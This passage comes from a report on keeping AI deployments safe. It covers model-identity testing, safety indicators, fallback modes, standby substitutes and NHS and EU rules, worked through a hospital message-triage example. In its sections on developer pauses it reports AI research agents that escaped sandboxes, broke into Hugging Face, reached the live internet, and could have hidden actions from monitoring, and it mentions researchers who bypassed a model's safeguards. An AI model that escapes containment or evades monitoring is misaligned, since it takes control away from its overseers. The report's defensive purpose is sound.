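For remote models, Ristea and Mavroudis discuss cryptographic attestation. The provider would run the model in a sealed area of the hardware that signs each answer and ties the signature to a fingerprint of the weights and configuration. Any change to either would produce a different fingerprint. Attestation needs the provider's cooperation, special hardware and a system for managing keys that AI services do not yet have. Until providers build one, customers have to infer changes from the model's behaviour.

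### Testing a model's identity

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison between two samples of text. An operator could apply their method as follows:

1. Choose prompts that resemble the intended use. Gao and colleagues often used 25 fragments of Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from a trusted reference. For an open model, this is a copy of the published weights on the operator's own machine. For a closed model, it has to be the live service at an earlier date.
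3. Send the same prompts to the live service with the same settings.
4. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character.
5. Calculate the distance between the two samples, and work out how often chance alone would produce one as large.

The distance is the average match within the reference sample, plus the average match within the live sample, minus twice the average match between the two. Suppose two replies from the same sample agree at 12 positions on average, in both the reference and live samples. If a reference reply and a live reply agree at only 9 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

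To see whether 6 is large, the operator pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating both the split and the calculation perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the splits give 6 or more, a distance that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. An operator that accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would conclude that the service differs from the reference.

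In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in precision, from 32 bits per weight to 16. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

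The false-alarm rate matters more when the operator repeats the test. At a 1% rate, a daily test gives three or four false alarms a year, and a weekly test gives about one every two years. The hospital can confirm an alarm with new samples before acting on it. For a closed model, it should collect many spare reference replies on the first day, because it can't collect more from the original model after a change.

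Later methods make frequent testing much cheaper. Before a model produces a word, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some services return the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and compare the probabilities for the first word of the reply. They estimate that hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months they monitored 189 services and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. That is 0.86 changes per service per year. They could not confirm most of the suspected changes. Of the companies they asked about earlier suspicions, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

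The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues works on services that return only text. It searches for prompts on which two first words are almost equally likely, so the model may give either one even at its least random setting. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. They used it to flag 8 of 53 services as changed in 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per service per year. The services were mostly cheap ones, so the rate may be lower for a large developer's own service.

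### Permitted changes and partial swaps

A sensitive test also detects changes that the provider is entitled to make. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one open model in nine configurations that an honest provider of coding agents might use, for example with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each of six published tests gave a false alarm in at least one configuration, and the test by Gao and colleagues gave one every time reasoning was off. Collecting more replies makes false alarms more likely, because a larger sample makes the permitted difference easier to detect.

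Lu and colleagues therefore list the permitted configurations, collect reference answers from each, and accuse the provider only if no single configuration fits all the evidence. In their experiments, the rate of false accusations was consistent with a 5% limit in all 18 settings. The method distinguished swapped models from permitted ones almost perfectly in most settings, but missed some blends of a model with its predecessor.

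They wanted to know whether customers get the model they pay for, but the hospital needs to know whether its evidence still applies. For that purpose, switching off reasoning counts as a change even if the provider is entitled to make it. The hospital should list only the configurations in which it has measured the miss rate, and treat any other as a new model.

Partial swaps are harder to find. If a service answers a fraction ε of requests with another model, its outputs follow the mixture

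Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the advertised model's distribution and R the other model's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. A 10% dilution with a model that misses 1 in 100 urgent messages would raise the hospital's rate from 0.0005 to 0.00145, which is over its limit.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested two older methods against 10% dilution. One was the test by Gao and colleagues, and the other was from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which ranks each live reply among replies from an authentic copy. Once the company had recalibrated both to tolerate permitted configurations, neither detected the dilution in 200 requests. The company's own method looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. It caught 10% dilution at least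 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the replacement was the model's previous release, it never caught the dilution. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so the hospital could not use it on a closed model.

### What an identity test cannot detect

A test that compares the live service with itself on an earlier day can't show that the service was running the right model on that earlier day. If the provider changed the model after writing the system card but before signing up the hospital, every later comparison would still pass.

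A pass also covers only the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof that the reseller serves the right model. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and treat them differently. *AgentProv* (2026) says that its test cannot catch a provider that knows the prompts and replays the right model's pattern of answers. The hospital can make this harder by writing new prompts and sending them from its usual account among ordinary messages.

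How much a model's wording has changed doesn't show how dangerous the change is. A model might phrase its answers differently and still sort messages just as well. But a rise in the miss rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 would alter the result for only 0.15% of urgent messages, and an operator comparing 250 replies would almost certainly not notice it.

### Linking each check to a claim

To find out whether a change matters, the hospital needs a regression set, a fixed collection of old messages with known right answers that it reruns on a schedule. Suppose the approved model sorted all 500 urgent messages in the set correctly. If a new version missed 1 in 200 urgent messages at random, a rerun would have a 92% chance of showing at least one miss. If it missed 1 in 500, twice the hospital's limit, the chance would be 63%. A clean rerun therefore cannot replace the test on 2,995 messages, but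 a miss is a good reason to repeat that test.

The hospital could also include borderline messages, such as one that the approved model marks as urgent six times in ten. They are of little use for estimating the miss rate, but even a small change to the model should shift its answers to them.

Patients will write things that no fixed test set contains, so the hospital also needs safety indicators, which are figures it watches during live use. The number of messages marked urgent is easy to count but insensitive. If the model marks about 60 a day, the count often varies by about eight by chance. The model could start missing two of the day's 20 truly urgent messages, a hundred times the limit, without a noticeable change in the total.

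A better indicator is the number of the model's misses that the keyword filter catches and a nurse confirms. At the claimed miss rate of 1 in 2,000, two or more of these in one week should happen by chance about once in eight years. If the rate rose to 1 in 100 and the filter caught nearly all the misses, there would be that many in about two weeks out of five, so the hospital would probably notice within three weeks.

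Each check should belong to a particular claim or assumption, with a threshold that the hospital sets beforehand:

| Claim or assumption | What the hospital watches | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| The version that answers is the version tested. | The reported version name and a weekly identity test | A new name, or an alarm that a second test confirms |
| The model misses at most 1 in 2,000 urgent messages. | The regression set and the misses that the filter catches | A new miss in the set, or two confirmed misses in a week |
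| The filter recognises 95% of urgent messages. | A monthly run on newly labelled messages | A result below 95% |
| The model receives only English messages. | A random sample of its inputs | Any message in another language |
| The provider's test report is sound. | Notices from the provider and its evaluators | A correction or withdrawal |

Researchers use the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety case that changes with such data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes software that updates the case after each round of testing or monitoring, a tool for reviewers to check the evidence, and a registry of approved versions.

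If software automatically replaces last month's miss rate with this month's, the document looks current even though nobody has reconsidered the argument that uses the number. When an indicator breaches its threshold, the claim should therefore be marked as open until a named person has examined it, and the hospital should use fallback arrangements made in advance. That person should not be able to close the claim just by relaxing the threshold. Periodic review is still necessary because indicators cover only the problems that someone thought to watch for.

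### When the operator makes the change

The hospital can also invalidate the provider's evidence if it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the hospital's own examples, such as old messages and their correct queues. This is a reasonable way to teach the model local rules, but it produces a model that the provider never tested.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures this as a rise in the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely, which developers train chat models to keep near zero. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Safety fell substantially in both, though less than after training on harmful examples. The researchers' own fine-tuning method preserved much more of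 the models' safety, but a hospital would have to confirm that result on its own model.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behavior on others. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code for just 42 steps, their test could distinguish its continuations of Wikipedia text from the original model's more than half the time. The hospital therefore can't assume that training on message queues affects only how the model sorts messages. It would have to repeat any of the provider's tests cited in its safety case, including those for hidden instructions.

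Adding tools raises the same problem, even without any training. If the hospital lets the model look up a patient's record before sorting a message, misleading text can also reach the model through the record, and the provider's results for single messages no longer describe the system. Even a new line in the hospital's instructions, such as "treat fever in an infant as urgent", creates a configuration that nobody has tested.

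The hospital can rerun its 2,995 archived urgent messages after each of these changes, probably within a day. But if the hospital wrote the new instruction because the model had missed some of those messages, it has fitted the system to the test and needs new messages to measure the miss rate fairly.

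## What should happen when an assurance fails?

Messages keep arriving after one of the hospital's weekly checks raises an alarm, so staff have no time to debate whether the model is still safe enough to use. The hospital therefore needs a fallback, an action chosen in advance that keeps the system safe when a component or an assurance fails. The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong.

### Four kinds of failure

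A claim may have been false from the start, like Anthropic's statement to Claude that Irregular's tests had no internet access. Suppose the hospital learns, 90 days after it began to use its model, that the provider had counted only ambulance cases as urgent. Every classification the model has made is now in doubt. If the model or the keyword filter flags 170 of each day's 1,000 messages, the other 830 go to the routine queue, for a total of 74,700 over the 90 days. Nurses reading 40 an hour would need about 1,870 hours to review them. The hospital would do better to begin with patients who arrived at an emergency department within two weeks of sending a "routine" message.

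A claim can also be true at first and later become false, for example because the provider changes the model. The hospital then has to search only the messages sent since the model last passed a check. With weekly checks, that means at most 5,810 messages, or 145 nurse-hours. With monthly checks, the search can take more than 600 nurse-hours, so frequent checks cost little and can save a lot of nursing time. A cautious hospital would go back one check further, because a test can miss a change.

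An operator may lose the ability to check a claim even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" in the summer of 2026, so a customer whose safety case called for a fresh test in August could not have had one. Stopping at once would be an overreaction, because an old result does not become false on the day it expires. But without a deadline, the operator may rely on the old result for years. It should allow a fixed period, run more tests of its own in the meantime, and treat the claim as lapsed when the period ends.

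Finally, the supplier can withdraw the component. The supplier's claims about it may all still be true, but the operator can no longer use it. The hospital needs to find another way to sort messages within hours, but it has no past errors to look for.

A supplier can also withdraw a model and answer requests for it with a different one, so customers may not notice the change. From 1 December 2026, Google automatically sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Anyone who still cited DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be applying it to a different model.

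### What a fallback rule contains

A usable rule has six parts:

- a trigger that two people would interpret in the same way, such as two confirmed misses in a week;
- an action that staff can begin without further analysis;
- a time limit for starting the action, and another for how long it may continue;
- a named person with the authority to decide, and a deputy for nights and holidays;
- the evidence that the operator needs before it returns to normal use;
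- steps to find and help people whom the failure has already harmed.

Starting a fallback should be easier than ending one. The nurse in charge of a shift should be able to start it alone, because a false alarm means some hours of extra work. Ending it should require someone more senior, preferably not the manager whose budget pays for the extra nurses. The hospital also has to decide in advance what evidence it needs before it resumes using the model, because after a week of reading messages by hand almost everyone will want the model back.

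The fallback needs an end date because it is usually less safe than the normal system. If the evidence is still missing by that date, the hospital has to choose a lasting replacement.

### How the developers restarted after their pauses

The pauses after the summer's incidents are real examples of deciding when to resume. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

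In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed-off environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October.

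A determined attempt to break a barrier is much better evidence than a statement that engineers have strengthened it. But OpenAI judged the results itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A safety case that cited OpenAI's monitoring should therefore still have listed those weaknesses as open three weeks after training restarted.

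Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, reports that most of the company's reinforcement learning was running again. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others were waiting for an update to the classifier, software that flags dangerous activity. Restarting in stages is a good pattern to copy because it let the company resume ordinary work without lowering the standard for high-risk environments.

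The pauses applied to the developers' own training, testing and internal use, so a hospital using an existing model would not have noticed an interruption. The hospital could have postponed any planned upgrade and asked which outside test results would arrive late.

### Why switching off is not always safe

In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a system poses no unacceptable danger. For many machines, that state is off. A factory press that has lost its guard should stop, and a railway signal that loses its connection should hold the train. But for an aircraft engine in flight or a patient's ventilator, off is the most dangerous state.

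The hospital's model is more like the ventilator, because without it 1,000 messages arrive each day in no useful order. The software could send them all to the urgent queue. No urgent message would then be in the routine queue, so the hospital would meet its limit on misplaced messages, but a message about chest pain could wait behind 900 others. The hospital therefore also needs a limit on waiting time, such as two hours for any urgent message.

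Designers of automated vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not finish its trip. It is called "minimal" because some risk remains. A car stopped on the hard shoulder is safer than one stopped in a motorway lane, but a car whose cameras have failed may only be able to brake in its lane. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, the car first signals the driver to take over, and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself.

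Even a sensible fallback can do harm if the system misjudges what has happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is the right response to most minor collisions, but in this case the taxi should have stayed still.

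### Reduced modes and conditional certificates

When an assurance fails, a system can often switch to a reduced mode instead of stopping completely. In this mode it does less, but what it does can still be justified. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, developed conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), a method for choosing such modes automatically. An early application was farm machinery, where one company's baler may control another company's tractor.

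Unlike an ordinary safety contract, a ConSert has several guarantees, each with its own conditions:

(Dᵢ ∧ Eᵢ) ⇒ Gᵢ

Gᵢ is one guarantee that the component can give. Dᵢ is what it demands from other components, and Eᵢ is evidence that software can check while the system runs. Engineers write and review the safety argument for every guarantee during development. In operation, the components exchange data on which guarantees they can currently give, and the system selects the best mode whose conditions all hold. For example, a baler might steer the tractor's speed only if the tractor guarantees that it will obey a stop command within half a second. If the tractor loses that guarantee, the baler goes back to showing advice to the driver.

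The hospital could define three modes in the same way:

- **Normal.** The model sorts the messages and the filter checks the routine queue. This requires a confirmed version, current tests and a filter that recognises 95% of urgent messages.
- **Ranking.** The model still answers, but the hospital no longer trusts it to call a message routine. Nurses read the messages that the model or the filter flags, followed by as many others as they can.
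- **Filter only.** The model is unavailable or useless, and the keyword filter alone decides what nurses read first.

The method suits machines such as tractors, which can signal that a brake sensor has failed, better than it suits language models. A model cannot signal that it has begun to miss fevers in infants, so the hospital has to supply that evidence from its own checks, and the evidence may be a week old when the software uses it. A ConSert also includes only the modes that engineers analysed beforehand, so it cannot handle a combination that nobody considered.

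### The hospital's rules

The figures in this table are illustrative. The nurse in charge can start any of the actions, and the hospital's safety lead, a senior clinician, decides when to return to normal.

| Failure and trigger | Action | Time limits | Evidence needed to resume | Harm already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False from the start: the provider or an evaluator corrects a result on which the miss rate depends | Ranking mode | Start within 1 hour, review after 7 days | No misses on 2,995 urgent messages, labelled by the hospital's own definition | Search routine messages back to the first day of use, starting with later emergency patients |
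| Lapsed: a second test confirms a change of model, or nurses confirm two misses in a week | Ranking mode | Start within 1 hour, review after 7 days | The same test, passed by the new version | Search back to the last check but one |
| Uncheckable: the version name disappears, or an outside test is overdue | Normal mode, with the regression set rerun daily | 30 days, then treat as lapsed | A renewed check, or an argument that does not need it | Keep all messages and answers, so that a later search is possible |
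| Withdrawn: the service returns only errors for 15 minutes | Filter-only mode, then a substitute | Start at once, substitute within 24 hours | A substitute that has already passed the test | Read every message that arrived before staff noticed |

When a provider gives notice that it will withdraw a model, the hospital needs to set a deadline for replacing it. If the notice period is six months, the hospital might require a tested replacement to be running a month before the withdrawal.

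### Does the manual fallback work?

A plan to have nurses read the messages works only if the hospital has enough nurse time. If a nurse reads 40 messages an hour, 1,000 messages a day take 25 nurse-hours. If the hospital can find only 10 nurse-hours, 600 messages will go unread. If nurses read in order of arrival, those will include about 12 of the day's 20 urgent messages.

Suppose the filter flags 150 messages a day, including 19 of the 20 urgent ones. Nurses read those first, in under four hours, and have time for 250 of the other 850. The one remaining urgent message then has a 600/850 chance of staying unread, so the hospital overlooks about 0.7 urgent messages a day, compared with 12 without the filter. That is still 35 times its limit of 0.02 a day. Over 18 days it would overlook about 13, although it has decided to tolerate only about seven in a year.

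If the model is still producing output, the hospital should keep using it to rank messages, even if its quality is in doubt. Suppose its miss rate has risen to 1 in 100. The model and the filter together flag 170 messages a day, and the other 830 contain at most 0.2 urgent ones. Nurses have time to read 230 of those 830, which leaves about 0.14 urgent messages unread a day. If the hospital switched the model off, 0.7 would go unread. Even with the faulty model in full control, at most 0.2 would go unread. Switching it off is better only if the model misses far more than 1 in 100, or if an attacker can make it flood the urgent queue.

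The plan must also cover the 600 messages that nobody reads. Every sender should immediately receive an automatic reply warning that an answer may take more than a day and giving a number to call about symptoms. The unread messages can't be left until the next day, because another 600 will join them. The hospital has to find 15 more nurse-hours a day, perhaps through a staffing agency, or reduce the number of messages. If 300 of them concern parking and appointments, a separate form handled by clerks would cut the nurse-hours needed each day from 25 to 17.5, although some patients would mention chest pain on the wrong form. When nurses choose the 250 extra messages, they should start with those about infants and recently discharged patients.

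Even 25 hours might not be enough. At 40 messages an hour, a nurse has 90 seconds for each, and a tired nurse might miss 1 urgent message in 100, which is ten times the hospital's limit. The hospital can measure the miss rate by mixing old messages with known answers into a practice session.

### Choosing a substitute

The hospital can prepare several kinds of substitute for its model. Each needs its own evidence and can fail for the same reason as the original.

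| Substitute | What the hospital must assure beforehand | How it can fail with the original |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version from the same provider | It passes the test on 2,995 urgent messages, and its retirement date is far enough away | The provider has an outage, closes the account or changes a filter that both versions use |
| A second provider's model | It passes the same test, with its own settings, and the contract permits patient data | Both use the same cloud company, misread the same messages or fall under the same government order |
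| Downloaded weights | They pass the test on the hospital's machines, and staff can run and secure them | The hospital's own network fails, or the weights belong to the same faulty model |
| Simpler software | The filter recognises 95% of urgent messages, and staff keep its rules up to date | A new kind of wording defeats both the model and the filter |
| People | Enough of them can start in time, and the hospital knows their miss rate | An epidemic raises the number of messages and keeps nurses at home |

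An earlier version of the model is the easiest substitute to connect, and it is a good remedy for a bad update. It does not help an operator that has lost access to the provider altogether, and it is available only until the provider retires it. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day. A hospital that had kept a fine-tuned GPT-5 in reserve and stopped paying attention to it could lose its fallback without noticing.

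A second provider protects against more causes of failure, but when a large provider fails, its other customers turn to the same few competitors, so the hospital should find out whether its contract with the second provider reserves any capacity. Downloaded weights protect best against withdrawal because no supplier can switch them off. One thousand messages a day is a light load, so a hospital might run a suitable model on a single server if it has someone who can maintain it.

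The keyword filter can only be a temporary substitute for the model. On its own it misses one urgent message a day, which is 50 times the limit. When it replaces the model, the system also loses its backstop, because nothing checks the filter. Most hospitals could reasonably return to an earlier version of the model after a bad update and switch to downloaded weights if they lose the provider, with the filter and nurses covering the hours until the replacement is running.

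### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company had to cut off every customer to comply. It had no reliable way to verify people's nationality in real time.

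The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls after 18 days. Access returned on 1 July, but customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no date for its return.

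A customer with a tested substitute could have continued the same evening. The substitute could have been another company's model or an earlier Anthropic model such as Claude Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. Customers were also fortunate that Fable 5 was only three days old, because few could have come to depend on it. A hospital outside the United States should not treat two American providers as independent, since one order could cover both.

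Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user. A software company that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore needed to repeat its tests in July and include Opus 4.8. If its software had kept retrying until the service answered, it would have resumed with an untested configuration without anyone deciding to. After any withdrawal, an operator should reconnect only when a person has seen the new test results.

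A standby can also come with different terms. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, and a hospital would want to settle that condition with its lawyers before an emergency. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, expected to "continue to see messiness" with models changing so quickly. Operators would be wise to plan for another withdrawal without notice.

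### OpenAI and Cursor

Users of Cursor, a tool for writing software, had far more warning when OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, and OpenAI's contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI announced its decision on 28 August in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* and proposed an end date of 12 November. That was 76 days away, the longest notice the contract provided. Cursor would receive no new OpenAI models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

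OpenAI did not cut off access on 12 November but extended it without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds its most capable ones. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs. The companies have not explained what these protections are, so users cannot judge how likely another dispute is.

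During the notice period, Cursor's users had three main options: switch to another company's model inside the tool, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or connect a personal OpenAI account and pay for it separately. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that a personal account did not work with autocomplete, background agents, automations or the command line. A team that used an automation to check every code change would have lost that check, even though its programmers could still chat with the same model.

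A Cursor co-founder said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the tool's model traffic. But a team that used only those models in Cursor would have depended on OpenAI entirely, and it had no say in the dispute because the contract was between two other companies.

Users who prepared for 12 November now have a tested substitute, though they may feel that they wasted their time. Those who did nothing were lucky. An operator should treat an announced end date as real until the supplier withdraws it, and delay only steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the old configuration. For 20 days after the date passed without a replacement date, access could have ended at any time, so users needed to keep their substitutes ready.

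### Is a standby worth the cost?

Standby arrangements cost money and go out of date while nobody uses them. Passwords expire, trained staff leave, and patients begin to write about a new drug that the old filter has never processed. Model settings also change. GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a level of reasoning effort, but TecAdmin notes that the recommended replacements for its smaller versions do not list that level. An engineer who changed only the model's name in an emergency could find that the new model rejects every request.

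For software, at least, the cost is small. Suppose each message, with the hospital's instructions, comes to 1,000 tokens (the units of text providers charge for), and the model replies with 500. At the December 2026 price of GPT-6.2 Sol, $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million out, a test on 2,995 messages would cost about $21. Running the standby on every live message, without using its answers, would cost about $7 a day, or $2,600 a year, and would let the hospital discover an expired password or a rejected setting the same day. The larger costs are the clinicians' time labelling the test messages, which is already done, and the legal work of sending patients' data to a second company.

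Keeping staff in reserve is far more expensive. Having 15 extra nurse-hours available every day would take 5,475 hours a year, which few hospitals would or should pay for. Four practice days a year would take 60 hours. On a practice day, staff work as if the model were unavailable, while a supervisor can still see its answers and steps in if an urgent message is waiting. Banks in the European Union must by law test their exit plans for important technology suppliers, but hospitals have enough reason to hold drills even without a legal duty.

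A drill is useful mainly for the times it measures. The hospital should record how long staff take to detect a problem, to diagnose which of the four failures it is, and to restore a mode that meets the limit. If the hospital sorts u urgent messages a day, misses a fraction f of them during the fault and a fraction r in the reduced mode, the number it misses altogether is:

u × [f × (days to detect + days to diagnose) + r × days to restore]

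If a bad update raises the miss rate to 1 in 100, the weekly test might take seven days to detect the change, and staff might take another day to diagnose it. In that time, the system could miss up to 20 × 0.01 × 8 = 1.6 urgent messages. Three days in ranking mode would add about 0.4, so the hospital should focus on faster detection.

After a withdrawal, by contrast, staff notice the errors within minutes, and nearly all the harm comes during restoration. An 18-day outage in filter-only mode loses about 13 urgent messages, while a standby that takes over within a day reduces that to fewer than one. The hospital can claim that benefit in its safety case only if it has timed the switch in a drill. After ransomware struck Ireland's health service in May 2021, staff shut down its computer systems and hospitals went back to paper. Restoring the systems took about four months, far longer than most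 plans for working on paper assume.

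## What do law and contract require of model providers and of those who rely on them?

Cursor's users could do little when OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the tool, because only Cursor had a contract with OpenAI. Many operators also have no contract with their model provider. The hospital needs raw test results, notice of changes and continued access to the version it tested, but it can insist on these only if a law or a contract obliges somebody to provide them. Health authorities in England and financial regulators in Europe already divide such duties between suppliers and users, and the European Union now has rules for AI models themselves.

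### Two safety cases in England's health service

In England's National Health Service (NHS), a new IT system needs two safety cases. Under the standard DCB0129, the manufacturer writes one for the product. Under its companion, DCB0160, the hospital or other organisation that uses the product writes another for its own staff and patients. Each also keeps a hazard log, which lists ways the system could harm patients, and appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who signs off the work. The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018.

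The manufacturer must share its safety case report with the buyer, describing the hazards the manufacturer found, the controls it built in and the controls it leaves to the buyer. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* contrasts this with the risk-management standard for medical devices, under which manufacturers can keep their files private and disclose only the remaining risks.

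The controls left to the buyer are assumptions of use. Suppose a company sells a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes, and 1 draft in 100 omits something important. The company's safety case relies on doctors to correct nine in ten of these drafts, which would leave 1 note in 1,000 wrong. The hospital's own safety case has to show that its doctors do this. If they are rushed and correct only half, 1 note in 200 stays wrong, even though the company's report was accurate.

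A health organisation buying a system must also ensure that the manufacturer and the system comply with DCB0129, according to a requirement quoted in NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160*. This works less well after the sale, because DCB0129 obliges the manufacturer only to "make available" its safety report. According to the consultancy Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), many manufacturers email every update to their customers, but hospitals can struggle to find out that others have a new release coming and to get its safety report. An AI product whose model changes every few months would make this problem worse.

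NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes how, for some systems, its Clinical Safety Group reviews the manufacturer's documents and then authorises the release. For other systems, the buyer has to judge the manufacturer's safety case without this review.

### AI note-taking tools

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies this division of duties to tools that draft clinical notes. A hospital should ask for the supplier's DCB0129 report, complete its own DCB0160 documents and keep monitoring the product with data collected independently of the manufacturer. The hospital should also check that the tool works for patients with different accents. A trial of up to four months does not exempt the supplier from compliance.

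NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers with their supporting evidence, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. A hospital that cited a registry entry as proof of safety would repeat the Nimrod mistake of relying on an endorsement from someone who had not examined the evidence.

On 29 July 2026, the medical device regulator clarified which ambient voice tools it regulates. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders, explains that products that support diagnosis or treatment are medical devices, but some that only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not. The DCB standards apply either way, so for a simple note-taker they now cover much of what device regulation might have covered. The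 letter also tells boards to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

A hospital may have to pay for harm to a patient even if the supplier was at fault. NHS England's guidance warns that liability can default to the hospital if nobody can establish another liable party, or if the supplier has too little insurance. It also describes this area of law as largely uncharted, with few court cases to rely on.

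### Where the model provider falls

Neither standard gives a separate role to the company whose model runs inside the product. DCB0129 allows for chains of suppliers, since the organisation that receives a safety case report may be another manufacturer. But a general-purpose language model is not in itself a health IT system, so its provider can reasonably say that it has no such report to share. The note-taking company therefore has to cover the model in its own safety case, using whatever the provider publishes and whatever tests it can run itself.

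This may change. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all 11 of its 2025 focus groups named AI governance as a critical gap, and that none found another standard that could replace the pair. NHS England then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It asked whether the standards should cover integration with third-party systems and accountability for risks that pass from one system to another, and whether the guidance should extend to AI. It plans to publish its response before revising the standards.

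A revised version could have more legal force. Health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, but a legal change in July 2025 allows new standards to require compliance. A second change, in force since 5 February 2026, allows standards to bind IT providers directly. NHS England could use this power on the note-taking company, but it has not decided whether a revised standard would also apply to the company's model provider.

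### Contracts and exit plans in finance

Financial regulators go further into the contract itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm stays fully responsible for work that it gives to a technology supplier. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to include:

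- measurable performance targets;
- notice of any development that could materially affect the service;
- rights for the firm, its auditors and its regulators to inspect the supplier;
- a transition period during which the supplier keeps working after the contract ends.

Article 28 also requires the firm to have an exit plan and test it. For example, a bank that uses a language model to stop suspicious payments must know how it would keep checking payments if the model provider withdrew, and its contract must give it time to switch. If the bank bought a fraud-detection product built on someone else's model, the contract must also state whether the supplier may subcontract the work and on what conditions.

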